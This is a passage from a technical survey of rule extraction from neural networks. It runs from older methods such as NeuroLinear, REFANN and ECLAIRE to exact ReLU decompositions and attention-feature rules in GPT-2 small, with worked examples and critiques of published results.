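Shorter rules aren't always more convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) studied plausibility, roughly the likelihood that a user accepts a rule as an explanation, by asking people which rule in a pair they preferred. People significantly preferred the longer rules on two data sets, about quality and mushrooms, and Fürnkranz and colleagues found no evidence that length made rules less plausible. But a person may accept a rule without being able to apply it, and these preferences don't measure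 fidelity to the network.

*Re-interpreting rules interpretability* (Adilova, Kamp and colleagues, 2023) proposes a simpler description of the rules when a rule model is still too large to read. The user can choose how coarse the description is and how closely it follows the original rules. If the rules came from a network, simplifying them this way would add another source of disagreement with the network.

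## What the methods assume about the network

Each extraction step in NeuroLinear and FERNN relies on some property of the network. Without that property, the rules may be longer or less faithful, or the step may not work at all.

### What each step needs

An interval boundary can be turned into a linear inequality on the inputs only if the network has a single hidden layer, because each hidden unit then takes its weighted sum directly from the inputs. In a second hidden layer, the weighted sum combines activations, which are curved functions of the inputs. Suppose H₁ = tanh(x₁) and H₂ = tanh(x₂), and a second-layer unit is high when H₁ + H₂ > 0.5. Its boundary passes through (0, 0.55) and (0.55, 0). A straight line through both points would reach x₂ = −1.45 at x₁ = 2, but the boundary is at x₂ = −0.50 there, so no linear inequality on the inputs describes this unit exactly. Methods for several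 hidden layers therefore work layer by layer, and each layer can add errors.

The same step requires an activation function that can be inverted at the boundary. The hyperbolic tangent can be inverted everywhere. ReLU is flat for negative sums but still works, because an activation above 0 always means a weighted sum above 0. If a function falls and then rises, two weighted sums can give the same activation. For example, GELU, a common choice in transformers, is below −0.1 when the weighted sum is between about −1.50 and −0.25. The conditions are still exact, but each interval needs two inequalities instead of one, joined by AND for the interval below −0.1 and by OR for the interval above it.

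Rules over intervals stay short only if the activations fall into few groups. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list this grouping as a general assumption of decompositional methods, which treat activations as discrete after training. Without such groups, the rules become inaccurate or too numerous to read. Chi2 and information gain also need class labels to choose the interval boundaries, so they don't apply directly to a network that predicts a number.

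Each unit must also have few relevant weights. Otherwise its inequality is too long to read, and it has too many binary input patterns to list. With continuous inputs, a disjunctive normal form is usually only an approximation.

The methods need access to the weights, and many also need control over training. Of the decompositional methods that search for rules, El Mekkaoui and colleagues list 9 that work on a network after ordinary training and 11 that first simplify it, for instance with a penalty on the weights. Without access to the weights, only pedagogical methods can be used.

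### Restricting the weights to −6, 0 and 6

Some older search methods, such as Fu's KT algorithm, make the stronger assumption that each hidden unit is either fully on or fully off, so their rules are reliable only if the activations are close to those extremes.

Blasig, in *GDS*, trains the network to meet this condition. His method, also called GDS, uses tanh units and adds a penalty that pushes each bias b towards 3 or −3 and each weight w towards −6, 0 or 6:

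bias penalty = |3 − |b||

weight penalty = |w| if |w| < θ, and |6 − |w|| if |w| ≥ θ

These values keep every weighted sum at least 3 away from zero. With binary inputs, weights of 6 add up to a multiple of 6, and adding an odd multiple of 3 gives another odd multiple of 3. Since tanh(3) = 0.995, the unit is almost fully on or off.

For example, suppose five binary inputs have weights of 6 and the bias is −21. The weighted sum is −3 when three inputs are 1 and 3 when four are 1, so the unit follows the rule "4 of 5". If the bias is limited to −3, three extra inputs that are always 1, each with a weight of −6, can supply the other −18.

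Training starts with θ = 1.5 and weights between −0.5 and 0.5, so the penalty initially pulls every weight towards zero. A weight passes θ only if the classification error pushes it there. GDS lowers θ by 0.5% after every 100 examples or so. It also strengthens the penalty when the classification error is below a chosen tolerance and weakens it when the error is above. When training stops depends on the accuracy of the rules, rather than the network, on separate examples.

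On a splice-junction problem with about 3,200 DNA samples, GDS reduced a network with about 5,000 weights and biases to three hidden units and 61 nonzero weights. One hidden unit is active if the five positions after the site match at least three of the four named nucleotides in the pattern GTAXG, where X is any nucleotide. Another is active only if the site comes just after C or T, then A, then G. If both are active, the network classifies the site as a boundary from coding to non-coding DNA. The test error was 6.75%, compared with 6.77% for an ordinary network, so the restriction did not reduce accuracy here.

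Converting continuous inputs to binary ones seemed to reduce accuracy more when Blasig predicted whether German interest rates would rise or fall over the next six months. He used 14 continuous economic series and put an extra layer in front of the network to turn each one into two binary inputs, with cut-offs that the network learned during training. The error was 25%, against about 20% for an ordinary network. But the test set held only about 45 of the 226 months, so the difference amounts to roughly two predictions. He also assigned the months to the training and test sets at random. Neighbouring months share most of their six-month forecast period, so both error rates are probably too low.

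Blasig acknowledges that threshold units can compute less than sigmoidal units in a network of the same shape. He suggests that another type of rule may suit the problem better if training can't reduce the classification error and the penalty together.

### When a concept is spread over several units

Even an exact condition for a hidden unit can mislead a reader who looks at that unit alone. Suppose a lending network has two binary inputs: x₁ is 1 if the applicant repaid an earlier loan, and x₂ is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain district. The network approves the loan (class 1) when S exceeds 0.5:

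H₁ = tanh(4x₁ + 4x₂ − 2)

H₂ = tanh(4x₁ − 4x₂ + 2)

S = σ(4H₁ + 4H₂ − 4)

| Repaid (x₁) | In the district (x₂) | H₁ | H₂ | S | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.964 | 0.964 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.964 | −0.964 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.964 | 0.979 | 1 |

The network's output depends only on whether the applicant repaid, but neither hidden unit represents repayment by itself. H₁ is high when the applicant "repaid or lives in the district", and H₂ is high when the applicant "repaid or lives elsewhere". Because H₁'s outgoing weight is positive, an auditor who read only its condition would conclude that living in the district helps, while the condition for H₂ suggests the opposite.

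If the network uses distributed representations, storing a concept as a pattern over many units, rules for single units describe fragments that may mean nothing to a person. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) makes the same point about deep networks, whose hidden units need not correspond to features that people recognise. One could train networks to avoid such patterns, but requiring this would exclude most networks already in use.

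The usual reply is that the hidden conditions are only intermediate steps, which disappear when the method merges them. In the lending network, class 1 requires both units to be high:

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂)

Multiplying this out and simplifying leaves only x₁, so the merged rule is "if the applicant repaid an earlier loan, approve". This rule is correct for all four inputs, even though neither unit has a sensible meaning of its own.

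The reply is convincing when there are few hidden units and a few activation intervals preserve all the information needed to compute the output. It is weaker when a concept is spread over many units, because multiplying out their conditions can produce a huge number of AND combinations. Merging also can't restore differences in activation that the grouping step discarded.

### Continuous outputs and REFANN

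*Opening the Neural Network Blackbox*, by Setiono, Leow and Thong, drops the assumption that the output is a class. Its method, REFANN, works on a network with one hidden layer of tanh units and a single output unit that adds up the weighted activations. REFANN replaces each tanh curve with three straight lines instead of dividing activations into intervals.

Let z be a unit's weighted sum and m the largest value it takes on the training examples. The approximation is

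L(z) = z, if −z₀ ≤ z ≤ z₀

L(z) = tanh(m) − (m − z)(1 − tanh²(m)), if z > z₀

with a mirror image for z < −z₀. The middle line touches the curve at zero, and the upper line touches it at m. They meet at z₀ = [tanh(m) − m(1 − tanh²(m))] / tanh²(m). For m = 2, the lines meet at z₀ = 0.885 and the upper line is 0.823 + 0.071z. The largest error is at the meeting point, where the approximation gives 0.885 and the hyperbolic tangent 0.709.

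On each line, the approximate activation is a linear function of the inputs. If every hidden unit stays on one of its lines, the network's output is also approximately linear. A network with h hidden units therefore has up to 3ʰ regions, each with its own linear equation, so eight units give up to 6,561 regions. REFANN produces a rule only for regions that contain examples. Each rule's conditions are linear inequalities, as in NeuroLinear, but its conclusion is a linear equation instead of a class.

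Setiono and colleagues demonstrate REFANN on data about 209 computers, where the task is to predict relative performance from six attributes. Pruning reduced eight hidden units to one and removed two attributes. The remaining attributes were minimum memory, maximum memory, cache and maximum number of channels. They combine into the score

s = 3.00 MMIN + 2.69 MMAX + 258.10 CACH + 281.53 CHMAX.

The training examples fell on only two of the unit's three lines, so there are two rules:

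- If s < 111,189, then performance = 4.96 + 0.0036 MMIN + 0.0032 MMAX + 0.3086 CACH + 0.3366 CHMAX.
- If s ≥ 111,189, then performance = −453.03 + 0.0159 MMIN + 0.0143 MMAX + 1.3662 CACH + 1.4903 CHMAX.

Under these rules, one more unit of cache raises a computer's predicted performance by 0.31 if its score is low and by 1.37 if its score is high. Every other attribute also has a coefficient about 4.4 times as large in the second rule, because both equations depend on the same weighted sum.

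On a test set of 21 computers, the average absolute error was 11.5 for the pruned network, 13.0 for the rules and 35.4 for ordinary linear regression. This split was unusually favourable. Ten-fold cross-validation on the same data gave average errors of 27.4 for the pruned networks and 30.0 for the rules, both more than twice as high. A regression tree with a linear equation in each leaf had an error of 35.7, so the rules' advantage over other methods was probably much smaller than the worked example suggests.

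On all ten data sets that Setiono and colleagues tested, the rules had a higher average error than the pruned networks, by between 0.1% and 21%. The average number of rules ranged from 2.3 for breast-cancer recurrence to 67.5 for Boston housing. Accuracy fell most on an artificial data set, where the network had five hidden units and the method extracted about 35 rules. Setiono and colleagues conclude that three lines approximate the curve poorly when the relationship is highly nonlinear, and advise using the network itself for predictions in such cases. They also point out that their lines always overestimate the size of the activation, so a better fit should reduce the error without adding regions.

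REFANN's main source of error would disappear with ReLU units, because their activation function already consists of two straight lines. The number of possible regions would still grow exponentially with the number of units.

### Łukasiewicz networks

Another response is to build a network whose units are logical formulas from the start. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) uses a logic in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). "Not x" is 1 − x, "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1), and "x or y" is min(1, x + y). When x and y are each 0 or 1, these are the ordinary logical operations.

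Each unit limits its weighted sum to the range 0 to 1. Training forces the weights to −1, 0 or 1 and the bias to a whole number. If p weights are 1 and n are −1, the unit is an AND of its inputs when the bias is 1 − p and an OR when the bias is n, with each negatively weighted input negated. For example, weights of 1 on x and −1 on y give "x and not y" when the bias is 0 and "x or not y" when it is 1.

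Some permitted units compute neither a conjunction nor a disjunction. For example, a unit with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes the rule "2 of 3" on binary inputs. Leandro splits such a unit into a tree of two-input units and keeps the tree whose output is closest to the original, so the extracted rule is no longer guaranteed to match the unit exactly.

He also relaxes the limit on depth by adding shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer to a unit that combines it with the layer's output. This unit has two inputs with weights of 1, so whatever the layer computes, the unit is an AND if its bias is −1 and an OR if its bias is 0. The layer's own units still need readable weights.

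Leandro trained the networks in three ways on six public data sets, with ten runs each. The first method used a second-order optimiser and shortcut connections. The second computed outputs with rounded weights while adjusting unrounded copies. The third added a penalty that includes the term w²(1 − w²), which is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and positive in between. The first method often failed to produce whole-number weights, and it failed in all ten runs on the breast-cancer data. The other two always produced them.

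The best formulas are short and accurate. For MONK-3, a problem about imaginary robots, one run produced a formula that uses only body shape and jacket colour and classifies 97.2% of the test examples correctly. In the public definition of MONK-3, robots with a green jacket and a sword also belong to the class. A formula that omits this exception misses 12 of the 432 test robots, or 2.8%, which matches the run's error rate. Leandro attributes the errors to noisy labels, but in the public definition only the training examples contain noise.

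For heart disease, a five-attribute formula reached 85.0% accuracy. It classifies a patient as healthy if either of two conditions is sufficiently true. One is low blood pressure, little ST depression and no narrowed vessels. The other is a high maximum heart rate, no narrowed vessels and some kind of chest pain.

Average results were much worse. On MONK-3, the method that found the formula averaged 71.4%. On heart disease, the three methods averaged between 57.0% and 60.7%, while always answering "healthy" would have scored 60.7% (37 of the 61 test patients). The penalty method, which produced the heart formula, averaged 60.0% with no variation between its ten runs, so the run with 85.0% can't be one of them. NeuroLinear's rules averaged 78.15% on a slightly different selection of the same patients. These averages suggest that restricting the weights usually reduces accuracy a great deal,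 although Leandro calls the framework mature.

The formulas are also easy to misread when the inputs are continuous. If three statements each have a truth value of 0.7, their AND is only 0.1, so someone who reads "and" in the ordinary way could easily predict the wrong class. Checking the formulas numerically is simpler, because each AND compares a sum of inputs and negated inputs with a whole number. In effect, the formulas are oblique rules whose coefficients are all 1 or −1.

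### Bernstein activations

El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, leave the weights free and constrain the activation function instead. They want networks small enough for cheap, low-power chips, so they train a small network to imitate a larger one. For tabular data, each hidden unit of the small network applies a Bernstein polynomial of degree 3:

σ(t) = c₀(1 − t)³ + 3c₁t(1 − t)² + 3c₂t²(1 − t) + c₃t³

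Here t is the unit's weighted sum, rescaled from a fixed range to between 0 and 1. The network learns the four coefficients, so the curve can rise, fall, or do both. The training procedure fixes each unit's range after a short warm-up and replaces any sum outside that range with the nearest limit.

The method divides each curve at its peaks, valleys and inflection points, and also at regular intervals. If the coefficients are 0, 1, 1 and 0, for example, the polynomial simplifies to 3t(1 − t), which peaks at t = 0.5. For a unit whose weighted sum is x₁ − 2x₂ and ranges from −2 to 4, the peak is at a weighted sum of 1 and separates the band −2 ≤ x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 1 from the band 1 ≤ x₁ − 2x₂ ≤ 4. The activation function doesn't have to be invertible, because the boundaries are already in terms of the weighted sum.

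Only the bands come directly from the network's weights and coefficients, and only from the first hidden layer. The method combines bands from different units into candidate rules and gives each rule the class that the network most often predicts for the training examples it covers. It then selects rules that agree well with the network and cover many new examples. To shorten the conditions, it keeps only the largest weights in each. An ordinary decision tree handles inputs that no rule covers. The result therefore only approximates the network, and much more loosely than a Łukasiewicz formula does at its best.

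On three data sets, networks with Bernstein activations were 0.25 to 2.12 percentage points more accurate than ReLU networks of the same size, so the constraint itself did not reduce accuracy in these experiments. Extracting the rules reduced accuracy on census data, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. The networks were about 84.5% accurate, and the rules with their fallback tree were 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points less accurate. The rule sets contained 29 to 85 rules and covered 78% to 96% of the test examples.

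On data from a gamma-ray telescope, El-Din and colleagues obtained 44 rules with an accuracy of 84.4%. ECLAIRE, an extraction method for deeper networks, had needed 396 rules to reach 84.6%. The rule counts exaggerate the gain in readability, because the new rules use bands with up to three coefficients and two limits, while ECLAIRE's conditions come from decision trees and compare one attribute with one number. The 44 rules contain about 400 numbers, not counting the fallback tree, and ECLAIRE's contain about 1,500, so the new set is roughly a quarter as long, although it has a ninth as many rules.

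## Applying the approach to deep networks and transformers

NeuroLinear and FERNN work on networks with a single hidden layer, so they need only one substitution. Describing a deep network's output in terms of its inputs requires repeating the substitution for every hidden layer, and the number of rules can grow extremely fast.

### Why the number of rules explodes

A rule about the last hidden layer might be "if A and B, then class 1", where A and B are conditions such as "unit 4's activation is above 0.3". If three cases in the layer below satisfy each condition, substituting them for A and B turns one rule into 3 × 3 = 9, because any case for A can go with any case for B. In general, a rule with m conditions becomes kᵐ rules if each condition has k cases.

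The rules also get longer, so the next substitution expands each one into more rules. If each alternative contains two conditions, the nine new rules have four conditions each, and the next substitution turns each into 3⁴ = 81 rules.

| Substitutions | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 729 | 8 |
| 3 | 4,782,969 | 16 |

Many of these rules would contradict themselves or repeat others, as in the three-input example at the beginning, where six combinations reduced to two rules. A program that simplifies after every layer may end up with far fewer rules than the table shows, but this is not guaranteed.

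### From CRED to ECLAIRE

Sato and Tsukimoto published CRED, the tree-fitting method compared with FERNN earlier, in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen extended it to deeper networks in DeepRED (2016). Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, describe how DeepRED works backwards from the output. In outline:

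1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activations in every layer.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's class from the last hidden layer, and turn its paths into rules.
3. For each condition in those rules, label every example by whether the condition holds. Fit a tree that predicts this label from the layer below.
4. Substitute the new rules for the conditions and multiply out.
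5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all the conditions refer to the inputs.

REM-D, a later version by Shams and colleagues, uses a newer tree program, C5.0, and saves memory by substituting each set of rules immediately after extracting it. Both methods still multiply out the substituted rules, so their running time can grow exponentially.

Multiplying out also makes the number of rules unstable. If a rule has four conditions and the trees give five alternatives for each, it expands into 5⁴ = 625 rules. A slightly different training sample might give six alternatives for each, which would make 6⁴ = 1,296 rules.

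Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' method, ECLAIRE, replaces a rule's whole condition at once. For each hidden layer separately, it learns rules that predict the network's class from that layer's activations. If a rule begins "if A and B", ECLAIRE labels every training example by whether A and B both hold, then learns rules that predict this label directly from the inputs. These new rules replace the old one and predict the same class.

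If describing the conditions of two intermediate rules in ECLAIRE takes 12 and 15 input rules, the result is 12 + 15 = 27 rules. A single DeepRED rule with two conditions that have 12 and 15 alternatives would become 12 × 15 = 180 rules. ECLAIRE pools the rules from all the hidden layers and assigns each input the class with the most votes, or a default class when no rule applies. When ECLAIRE uses C5.0, its running time grows at most linearly with the number of layers and cubically with the number of examples.

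ECLAIRE achieves this by using less of the network's structure. It doesn't trace how one layer produces the next, so it treats everything between the inputs and a given layer as a black box. In that respect it resembles a pedagogical method that learns from several intermediate outputs as well as the final one.

### How ECLAIRE performed

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks, using networks with two to five hidden layers. In the artificial XOR task, the class depended on whether exactly one of the first two inputs was above 0.5, and the other eight inputs were irrelevant. Two tasks used gene activity to predict the type of a breast tumour, and two came from particle physics. The last task was to recognise the 26 capital letters from 16 measurements of each image.

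They also trained C5.0 on the network's predictions without using hidden activations ("direct" in the table). All figures are averages over five-fold cross-validation.

| Task | Fidelity, REM-D | Fidelity, ECLAIRE | Fidelity, direct | Rules, REM-D | Rules, ECLAIRE | Rules, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 88.2% | 91.4% | 53.0% | 3,337 | 87 | 1 |
| Tumour receptor | 92.3% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 1,573 | 48 | 22 |
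| Tumour tissue | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 71 | 30 | 13 |
| Gamma rays | 81.1% | 87.4% | 85.4% | 3,617 | 396 | 58 |
| Neutrinos | 87.3% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 1,183 | 1,485 | 151 |
| Letters | 4.0% | 55.7% | 60.3% | 13,144 | 1,219 | 468 |

ECLAIRE matched or exceeded REM-D's fidelity on every task and produced fewer rules on all but the neutrino data. A version of DeepRED that also used C5.0 had about the same fidelity as REM-D and usually produced even more rules. On XOR, the standard deviation of the rule count was 6,281 for REM-D, nearly twice its mean, and 16 for ECLAIRE.

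ECLAIRE's time savings were less consistent. It took 4 seconds on XOR, against 116 for REM-D, and about one minute on the gamma-ray data, against six. On the neutrino data, both took just under 50 minutes. ECLAIRE could use six processor threads at once, which REM-D's layer-by-layer procedure can't, but REM-D finished within the six-hour limit only with heavy restrictions on the size of its trees. ECLAIRE used less memory than REM-D on the letters data (2.8 gigabytes against 38) but more on the tumour-receptor task (9.5 against 7.3).

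ECLAIRE compares less favourably with the direct method. Except on XOR, its fidelity was at most 2 percentage points higher, and it needed two to ten times as many rules. On the letters, the direct method had higher fidelity. XOR differs because a tree, like Chi2, considers one variable at a time and so has no reason to split on either relevant input. The network's hidden layers had already combined the two inputs, so ECLAIRE could split on the hidden activations. Even so, it produced 87 rules for a task that needs only two rules and a default.

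On the tumour-tissue task, 91.3% of patients had the same tissue type, so always predicting that type would have been more accurate than any of the extracted rule sets, which were 87.9% to 89.4% accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that gives no credit for always predicting the most common type, and ECLAIRE did best on that measure.

One of the figures reported for the neutrino network and ECLAIRE's rules must be wrong or come from different examples. The network's reported accuracy is 97.9%, and the rules' predictions differed from the network's on 5.4% of examples. The rules should therefore have been at least 92.5% accurate, but their reported accuracy is 91.4%.

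On the letters, fidelity depended more on the tree program than on the choice between ECLAIRE and the direct method. Switching to CART, another tree program, raised ECLAIRE's fidelity from 55.7% to 85.3% and the direct method's from 60.3% to 85.2%. Giving ECLAIRE the raw inputs as an extra layer raised its fidelity to 88.8%, but this version needed 4,800 rules.

### The exact alternative for ReLU networks

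Decision trees fitted to examples only approximate a network. A network whose hidden units are all ReLUs can be described exactly, because it is linear within each pattern of active units.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden units:

r₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

r₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The network outputs class 1 when r₁ + r₂ > 0.5. There are four patterns of active units, and each pattern has its own linear test:

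| x₁ + x₂ > 1 (r₁ on) | x₁ > x₂ (r₂ on) | Class 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Never |
| Yes | No | x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 |
| No | Yes | x₁ − x₂ > 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | x₁ > 0.75 |

This table is an oblique decision tree. Its root tests whether r₁ is on, the next level tests r₂, and the last level tests the output. The tree gives the same class as the network for every input, including inputs unlike any training example.

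A ReLU network with more layers can also be converted into a decision tree. For each pattern of active and inactive units in the first layer, that layer's activations are linear functions of the inputs. The second layer's conditions are therefore linear inequalities in the inputs too, so the tree can branch on them next, and the boundaries stay straight within each region. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) presents an algorithm that builds such a tree from the weights and biases of a fully connected ReLU network.

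Trees of this kind are usually far too large to read, since a network with N hidden units may have 2ᴺ patterns. *Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that a network that recommends one of K options, such as medical treatments, has an equivalent tree of depth N + K(K − 1)/2, with one test per hidden unit and one comparison for each pair of options. For 20 hidden units and three options, the depth is 23, so the tree could have more than 8 million leaves.

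The gamma-ray network in ECLAIRE's tests had ten inputs and three ReLU layers, with 64, 32 and 16 units. Geometry rules out many activation patterns, but the first layer alone could still divide the input space into about 184 billion regions. If it did, nearly all of them would contain none of the 19,020 available examples.

Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, used the equivalence in the opposite direction, training a special kind of network as a way to learn oblique trees. M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, because different branches share the same weights. The network therefore stores the tree compactly, but this benefit is lost if the tree is written out in full.

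### NN2Rules

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, measured the size of an exact description of a network written as propositional rules. Their method works on ReLU networks whose inputs are categories or numbers divided into bins. It describes each hidden unit by a list of rules, each paired with the linear function the unit computes when that rule applies.

They illustrate it with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size. In this formula, each word stands for 1 if it describes the tomato and 0 otherwise:

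n₁ = max(0, 4 red + yellow + small + 2 medium + 2 big − 5)

n₂ = max(0, 3 red + 2 yellow + 2 small + 3 medium + 3 big − 5)

The tomato counts as ripe when n₁ + n₂ is at least 1. Both units output 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big, and 0 for a small red tomato or any yellow one. This gives two rules for ripeness, "red and medium" and "red and big", and every other tomato is unripe.

With more units, combining their lists could cause the same explosion in the number of rules as in DeepRED. NN2Rules avoids most of it by always testing the attributes in the same order. Two rules are then compatible only if one begins with the whole of the other, as "red and small" begins with "red". Combining two lists of n rules gives at most 2n rules instead of n². However, the fixed order splits simple conditions into several rules. If colour comes first, a condition that depends only on size needs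 one rule for red tomatoes and another for yellow ones.

Lal and Mithal applied the method to four public data sets, using networks with just six units in the first hidden layer and three in the second. They counted the rules for the positive class only:

| Data set | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Rules that match a training example | Fidelity of those rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
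| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

A network with just nine hidden units therefore required 12,802 rules. An exact oblique tree for the same network could be smaller, with at most 2⁹ = 512 patterns and 1,024 leaves. But each of its tests could involve up to 41 binary inputs, so it wouldn't be readable either.

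Keeping only the rules that match a training example makes the list much shorter and lowers its fidelity by up to 5.5 percentage points. Fidelity drops further on test examples that the network misclassified, where the shortened list reproduced the network's answer only 54% of the time on the car data and 53% on the nursery data. The car figure probably rests on just 13 examples, because all three methods that Lal and Mithal compared with the exact rules have scores close to multiples of 1/13. An engineer looking for the network's mistakes therefore needs some of the rules that match no training example.

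### Rules for convolutional networks

Another way to avoid the explosion is to describe each layer separately, without combining the descriptions. Odense and Garcez did this for image classifiers in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*. The early layers of a convolutional network apply small filters to every part of the image, so each unit depends on only a small patch.

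The method describes each unit by an M-of-N rule. It uses information gain to split the unit's activation into high and low, then splits each of the unit's inputs in the same way. It reverses the conditions for inputs with negative weights and sorts all the conditions by the size of their weights. It then tests every rule of the form "at least M of the first N". For a unit with 128 inputs, it tests 8,256 rules instead of searching every possible subset.

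The chosen rule is the one with the lowest value of error + β × complexity. Complexity depends on the rule's length in disjunctive normal form, so raising β favours shorter rules. One unit in a network for classifying clothes had 25 inputs. With no penalty, its best rule had the form "5 of 13", which expands to 1,287 AND clauses. A mild penalty gave "3 of 4", and a heavy one gave a single condition. The reported errors for these rules are 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but the true values are more likely to be 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%, because a similar figure for the final layer differs from the accuracy table by a factor of 100.

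Rules for the final layer, which turns hidden activations into classes, were short and accurate. With β = 0.1, they matched the layer on 98.7% of examples for handwritten digits, 98.8% for clothes and 99.9% for faces. The baseline is high, however, because always answering "this is not a 7" would be right 90% of the time if the ten digits were equally common.

The hidden layers were much harder to describe. The worst was a layer of 128 units just before the final one, where the search found no M-of-N rule that was accurate enough, however complex. Odense and Garcez suspect that many inputs were each too weak to appear in a rule but together had a large effect, like the ten small weights in the twelve-input unit described earlier. They conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic but is still useful for some of its parts.

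Even for the final layer, no rule was accurate when the researchers trained the earlier layers to reconstruct images and added the classifier afterwards. Their abstract nevertheless lists this type of network among the successes.

Their figures also leave out the errors that joining layers would cause, because they gave each rule the network's true activations instead of the output of the rules for the layer below. If the rules for a layer of 128 units are each wrong 5% of the time, about six units are wrong for a typical input, and the next layer's rules receive those errors as input.

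NeSyFOLD, another method for convolutional networks, extracts rules using only the last layer of filters. Sawant and Krejčí's (2026) review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describes how it converts the filters' outputs into ones and zeros and learns rules that predict the class from them. It then names each filter by comparing the parts of images that activate it with human-drawn labels. The rules look like "if there is a bed and a pillow but no sink, then bedroom". They explain how the network gets from beds and pillows to "bedroom", but not how it recognises a bed.

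NeSyViT extends the idea to vision transformers, which combine information from the whole image instead of small patches. It replaces the network's last layer with a new one, trained so that each unit is nearly fully on or off, so the rules describe a modified network. One rule classifies an image as a bathroom if it contains no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. This works only if the other classes are rooms that tend to contain those things.

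### Rules for attention in a language model

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) applied rule extraction to GPT-2 small, an early language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Like other transformers, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one.

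Single numbers in these lists rarely have a clear meaning, because concepts are spread over many of them. Friedman and colleagues therefore first use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each list as a weighted sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. A feature might be active for Canadian cities. They then look for rules for when a feature in an attention head's output is active, given the features in the head's input.

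They describe three kinds of rule:

- A skip-gram rule holds when one feature occurs anywhere earlier in the text and another at the current token. "[Canadian city] … speaks" makes "English" more likely.
- An absence rule works the other way. "[Montreal] … speaks" makes "English" less likely.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs, or on whether it occurs more often than something else.

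The rules come from two scores, which they calculate from the head's weights. Let k be a feature at an earlier token, q a feature at the current token and u the output feature. The bold letters stand for their directions in the lists of numbers, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the head's weight matrices:

attention score(q, k) = **q**ᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K **k**

value score(k) = **k**ᵀ W_Vᵀ **u**

The attention score measures how strongly q makes the head attend to a token with k. The value score measures how much k then contributes to the output feature u. If both scores are high, "k … q" is a skip-gram rule for u.

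With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million pairs. Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 earlier-token features with the highest value scores and, for each of these, the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores. They rank the remaining 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how much each pair affects the output feature on sample texts. The final description is an OR of the best pairs, so it has the same form as a DNF.

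For one feature, the strongest pair was "If … then", which explained most of the feature's activity. Another feature responded to many kinds of text about cars, so its description needed more pairs, such as "vehicle … cruise".

Absence and counting rules arise because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others. Each earlier token's weight is proportional to eˢ, where s is its attention score. Suppose one token contains k, with a score of 1 and a value of 1, and another is neutral, with a score and value of 0. The output is e/(e + 1) = 0.73. Adding a distractor with a score of 2 and a value of 0 draws away most of the attention and lowers the output to 0.24. A second copy of k raises it to 0.39. If the feature is active above 0.3, the distractor turns it off and the second k turns it back on.

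In one real example, a feature responds to "://" followed later by "com", as at the end of a web address. If "twitter" also occurs, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the feature would probably miss this exception, because it appears only in texts that don't activate it.

### How well the attention rules fit

Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from every attention head and tested whether skip-gram rules could predict when each was active. They report that about 100 rules describe most of the features well. Choosing pairs by their effect on sample texts found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but gave more false alarms.

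Features in higher layers were harder to describe and needed more rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the dictionary of input features may be part of the reason. Skip-gram rules also can't represent counting or suppression, and suppression was common. The paper reports that a majority of features across all layers had a distractor, a word that makes the feature less active. For the first layer, it gives the share as over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. Suppression was rarer in actual texts, where only 5% to 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram also contained the distractor. Inserting distractors into texts did make the features less active.

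The test was fairly easy. The positive examples were the texts that activated a feature most strongly, and the negative examples were random texts where the feature was inactive. Few random texts resemble the positive examples, so a rule that was too broad could still score well. The rules also describe text incompletely. In the first layer, each input feature corresponds closely to particular tokens, but in later layers the input features need descriptions of their own. The method also has no rules for the layers between the attention layers.

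Covering all of GPT-2 small would take an enormous number of rules. The model has 144 attention heads, and each head's autoencoder has 2,048 features. At 100 rules per feature, attention alone would need about 29 million rules, in a model with roughly 124 million weights.

### What present work shares with the older methods

Friedman and colleagues work in mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to identify the algorithms inside neural networks. Much of the field's procedure is similar to that of NeuroLinear and FERNN. Researchers divide the network into parts, describe each part in terms of the parts before it, and discard connections that have little effect.

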